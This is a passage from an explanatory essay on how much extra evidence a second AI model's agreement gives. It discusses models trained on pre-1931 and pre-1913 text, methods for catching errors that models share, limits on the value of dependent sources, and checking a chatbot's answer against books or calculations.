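Agreement from such a model could be better evidence than agreement from a more accurate one. Suppose a consensus on a yes-or-no question is 90% likely to be right. An ordinary model encountered it thousands of times in training, and agrees with 98% of correct consensuses and 95% of mistaken ones. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.03, so confidence stays at about 90%. A second model never encountered the consensus and has less information about the subject. It agrees with 60% of correct consensuses and 20% of mistaken ones. Its agreement has a ratio of 3, which raises confidence to 96%, even though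 this model would be right only 62% of the time, compared with 89% for the first.

### Models trained on old text

Text written before a consensus formed cannot contain that consensus. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web pages. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

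Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are "all closely related to one another" because they all learned from the web, either directly or through other models' outputs. Talkie is less closely related to them. On a question that people could already investigate in 1930, its agreement with a modern model could be better evidence than agreement from a second modern model of the same accuracy.

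Models like talkie can also do a few simple things that nobody in their training text had done. After seeing a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, they sometimes wrote correct new ones. In one case, a model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. None of the correct programs was much more complicated than this.

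Later knowledge is hard to keep out of talkie. An earlier version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has learned some details of the Second World War. Such knowledge can get in when an archive misdates a document or an old book has a modern introduction. Later stages of training can also bring in modern ideas, and the researchers used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold conversations with it.

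Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with a 7-billion-parameter model. They removed library stamps and web addresses from the text, then trained the model to follow instructions on answers built from the words of pre-1913 documents. They tested it on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to those of earlier events, as it should, while a modern model showed little difference.

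These models are still weak. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions where guessing would score about 25%, the 1913 model scored 28% and talkie 36%. GPT-1900, which was trained only on text written before 1900, scored 24%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 52%. Some of the questions may be unfair to a model trained on nothing from the past century, but a model that scores this low can seldom provide a useful second opinion.

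### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence). A model that passed could not have been repeating physicists' consensus, provided its training data contained no later text.

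Early attempts at similar tests have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a report in *Nature*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that Michael Hla trained on data from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, along with the thought experiment about a lift that later helped Einstein. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of photons. More often it imitated the language of old physics without making sense of the observations. Even the promising answer is hard to interpret, because Hla, unlike the physicists of 1900, knew which clues mattered.

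Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's premises but could not have invented the premises, because there was too little data to infer them from. Models' failures so far are weak evidence for this, since models that struggle with school science would probably fail even if he were wrong. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 don't settle the matter either, because Zahavy already accepted that AI was becoming good at deduction.

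*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another test, in which an AI has to discover the hidden laws of an artificial world. The AI could not learn these laws from historical texts. In a related experiment that 张 describes, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model came up with a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong.

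### Removing or disguising one view

A cutoff date removes far more than the consensus, including all the evidence gathered since. Researchers could instead remove only the consensus view from the modern text. This would be difficult with a theory like general relativity, because exam questions, engineering manuals and novels assume it without stating it. If the researchers removed too much, they would also lose the measurements that support the theory, and they would learn little if the model then failed to reach it. Success would show that a model can reach the view without having read it, but not that the original model reached it that way.

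Disguising the question takes far fewer resources than training a new model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a 20-billion-parameter model which of two rival theories reinterpreted the existing ideas. Three of the five cases came from the history of science and two were invented. The model was right 87% of the time when the cases kept their names and 48%, about chance, when the researchers replaced every name. Relativity was the only case it still always got right, because it could recognize the formula.

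The model's accuracy also fell on the invented cases, from 83% to 25%, and it can't have remembered those. The names must therefore have helped in some way other than by reminding it of the history of science, perhaps by making the problem easier to understand. So the drop on the real cases is not enough to show that the model relied on memory and could not judge the theories. A researcher who disguises a question should include invented cases, to see how much of the drop comes from the disguise.

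Questions settled after training ended avoid both problems, because the model can be current and the question can keep its real names. But this works only if the cutoff date is accurate, and Luo and colleagues note that modern models' effective cutoffs differ from the reported ones. Late questions also keep only the answer out of the training data, so if people and models both tend to expect too much from new technology, they will still make the same mistakes about next year's inventions.

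Models with different training cutoffs could help test whether a verdict is independent of expert opinion. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes ChronoGPT, a set of yearly models from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available at the time. If the models' verdict changed in the same year as expert opinion, and no new evidence had appeared, the verdict probably depended on expert opinion.

### Tracing an answer to its training documents

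Researchers can also try to trace an answer back to the documents that produced it. One method searches the training text for passages that match the answer word for word. A match can show that the model is quoting, but the model may have learned the claim elsewhere, and the search misses passages that make the same claim in other words.

Another method, influence functions, estimates how the answer would change if a particular document had counted slightly more or less in training. This comes closer to measuring dependence, but for large models it relies on rough approximations. It can also be misleading when many pages repeat a claim. If 10,000 pages say that a drug is safe, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page seems to have little influence even though the answer depends entirely on the 10,000 together.

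Both methods require the training data, which the developers of the leading chatbots don't publish. Even a perfect trace would only identify documents, and someone would still have to check whether those documents were copied from each other.

Experiments that change the training data can give clearer answers about a model's abilities. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) varied how many of the facts in the data appeared exactly once, then tested models on materials science and genomics problems, using test sets that postdated the models' training. Models trained on more of these one-off facts found more of the right answers. This shows that models can reach some correct answers they could not have read, though it doesn't trace any single answer to a source.

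### Catching shared errors without an answer key

Most people who consult two models don't have access to the training data or know the right answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, investigated how much they can still learn about the models' shared mistakes. In their study, two models separately judge whether the same claims are true, and false agreement means that both accept a false claim. As a share of all false claims, it is

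false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between these errors. The first term is the false agreement expected from independent models, and the second is the effect of the correlation. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, false agreement is 0.5% when their errors are independent. It can rise to 5% if the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

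This formula requires knowing which claims are false. To avoid this requirement, the researchers paired each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two was true. For example, one claim might be that 61 is smaller than 72, and the other that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing which one is false. If two models both accept both claims, they have made the same error.

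| What both models accept | Do they share an error? | What someone without the answers sees |
|---|---|---|
| only the true claim | no | two consistent models that agree |
| both claims | yes | two models that contradict themselves |
| only the false claim | yes | two consistent models that agree |

The first and last rows look identical. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check proves that false agreement is at least 6%. It can't detect the other 4%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further analysis of the verdicts could do so without assumptions about which claims are true, because swapping which claim in a pair is true changes nothing an observer can see.

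The researchers tested 15 models with downloadable weights, from five families, on five datasets. The models tended to say yes too often, which made contradictions more common. After correcting for this, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. On the three harder datasets that had pairs of opposites, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false. Passing the check is therefore little reassurance, and it works worst for the models people would most want to use, because a model that rarely contradicts itself makes almost all its mistakes consistently.

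The researchers also read the models' verdicts with probes, simple classifiers that judge from a model's internal numbers whether a claim is true. Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but only because they were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers.

### Does it help to choose a model from another family?

People often try to avoid shared mistakes by choosing models from different developers. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

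This matters little to a user. Suppose a claim has even odds of being true, and there is a 70% chance that two models will both accept it if it is true. Their agreement would make the claim 87.7% likely to be true if the chance of both accepting a false claim were 9.8%, and 88.7% likely if that chance were 8.9%.

The formula explains part of this. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36.

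| Choice of second model | False agreement | Share of the first model's mistakes that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|
| same accuracy, correlation 0.36 | 9.8% | 49% |
| same accuracy, correlation 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
| accepts half as many false claims, correlation 0.36 | 6.3% | 32% |

Lowering the correlation reduces only the second term, while choosing a more accurate model reduces both. In the study, the benefit of mixing families was even smaller than in this example. Two of the five families had only one model, so those two models appeared only in mixed pairs. They were less accurate than average, but leaving them out did not reveal a large benefit.

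Individual pairs differed far more, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. A user would therefore do better to measure how often two models share mistakes than to rely on who developed them. On average, the less accurate of two probes rejected only about 40% of the false claims that the better one accepted.

The researchers also tried to identify which agreed claims were false. Reading both models' internal numbers worked no better than reading one model's, but a more accurate probe did better than either. The probes' confidence also helped identify false claims. Among the 10% of agreed claims where the less confident of two probes was least sure, 23% were false, compared with 10% of agreed claims overall.

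All these verdicts were single yes-or-no judgements, and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning. Models that work through a problem might share fewer mistakes. They might also share more mistakes when one checks text the other wrote, but the study did not test this.

### The limit on dependent sources

A user who knows how strongly sources depend on each other can weight them suitably, but weighting cannot add information that the sources lack. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent estimates, like dependent votes, are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

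Suppose several AI models estimate the value of a house, each with a typical error of $10,000, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5.

| Sources | Typical error of the best combination |
|---|---|
| one model | $10,000 |
| two models | $8,700 |
| ten models | $7,400 |
| any number of models | never below $7,070 |
| two models and one unrelated estimate | $6,500 |

The unrelated estimate in the last row is no more accurate than a single model, but adding it to two models works better than adding a million more models. It should get 43% of the weight, because the two models partly repeat each other.

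A source can even deserve negative weight. Suppose a website overstates the value of a $300,000 house by $40,000. One model copies the website's figure of $340,000. Another relies on the website for half of its estimate and answers $320,000. Their average, $330,000, is less accurate than the second answer alone. But doubling the second answer and subtracting the first gives $300,000, because the first contains the same mistake at twice the size. A source deserves zero weight when it provides no information about either the truth or the other source's mistake.

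Doing this subtraction in practice would usually be reckless. If the first model answered $340,000 because it had noticed a new kitchen, subtracting its estimate would make the result worse. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* gives a formal method for weighting dependent experts and finds that the result is quite sensitive to how dependent they are. Someone without a long record of two sources' errors should therefore treat a negative weight as a reason to ignore the source that receives it.

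When verdicts are dependent because they share evidence, the user can sometimes correct for the dependence exactly. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies experts whose opinions depend on each other in this way, and finds that the effects can be surprising. Suppose asthma starts at even odds, and a breathing test alone would make it 90% likely, a likelihood ratio of 9. Two models each use the test result and one piece of evidence that the other lacks, and each concludes that asthma is 75% likely, or odds of 3. Each model's own evidence must therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1/3. If those two pieces are conditionally independent, the combined odds are 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1, so asthma is only 50% likely. The combined probability is lower than 75% because it includes both pieces of evidence against asthma, while each model used only one. A user could discover this only by asking what evidence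 each model had used.

### Can a clever voting rule help?

When most voters share a mistake, a rule called "surprisingly popular" can sometimes find the right answer. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how others will vote. The winner is the answer that gets more votes than predicted, even if it comes second.

Suppose 60% of people think the capital of Australia is Sydney and expect 90% of others to agree. The other 40% know it is Canberra but expect 70% of people to say Sydney. The average prediction for Sydney is then 82%, but only 60% choose it. Canberra gets 40%, more than the predicted 18%, so the rule picks Canberra. The rule works because people who know the right answer often also know the popular mistake.

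Language models make this kind of mistake. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and measured each option's popularity by views of its Wikipedia page. When the models were wrong, they tended to choose the more popular options.

However, the rule seems to work less well with models than with people. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses a version that calculates the predictions from how the models' answers depend on each other, and proves that, under its assumptions, this version does worse on average than a simple majority vote. An inverse version, which predicts each model's answer as if the other models had answered differently, does better than the majority. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) combined three models' marks in four ways, including a modified "surprisingly popular"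 rule whose results it treats as exploratory.

These methods can only use differences between the models. If every model answers Sydney with the same confidence, no way of counting their votes will produce Canberra. This may be why Kohli found that giving the nine judges different weights recovered little of the accuracy they lost by making the same mistakes.

### Another voice or another route?

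Suppose a chatbot says that a well-known sentence comes from Darwin. A second chatbot may agree because both learned from websites that repeat the same false attribution. Searching Darwin's published works is a separate check, because a mistake on those websites would not affect the result.

Suppose the first chatbot's answer is 80% likely to be right. A second chatbot agrees with 90% of the first one's correct answers and 60% of its mistakes, so it catches the other 40% of mistakes, about the average rate for the probes. A search of Darwin's books confirms 90% of correct attributions, missing the sentences that come from letters. It also confirms 5% of mistaken attributions, because Darwin sometimes quoted other people.

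| Second source | Likelihood ratio if it agrees | Probability if it agrees | Probability if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| another chatbot | 1.5 | 86% | 50% |
| a search of the books | 18 | 99% | 30% |

Calculations and measurements can be useful in the same way. Someone who doubts a chatbot's figure for the interest on a loan can work it out in a spreadsheet, and someone who doubts that a sofa will fit through a door can measure both. Either check can go wrong, through a mistyped rate or a misread tape measure for example, but the chatbot is unlikely to have made the same error.

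A language model can help someone reach an answer in a new way, for example by writing a program or finding the right document. Its help adds more evidence when the program or document determines the answer than when the model recalls it. But a calculation that starts from a mistaken premise repeats the mistake. For example, when the coding agents chose the wrong circle, running their programs would only have reproduced the error.

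Consulting another model is most useful when there is no other practical way to check the answer, as with many questions of interpretation, or when the second model has evidence that the first lacked. The second model should also be accurate and have a record of catching the first model's mistakes. There is little point in consulting a model that is built from the first one or has already seen its answer. A quick calculation or a look at the original document is better than asking another model if it would settle the question.

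Whether a second chatbot is worth asking also depends on what the user would do with its answer. Someone who is 80% confident but would quote Darwin only at 90% or above gains nothing by asking. Agreement would raise their confidence only to 86% and disagreement would lower it to 50%, so they wouldn't use the quotation in either case. Someone willing to quote Darwin at 80% has more reason to ask, because the second chatbot will disagree about 16% of the time and could stop them from making a mistake.
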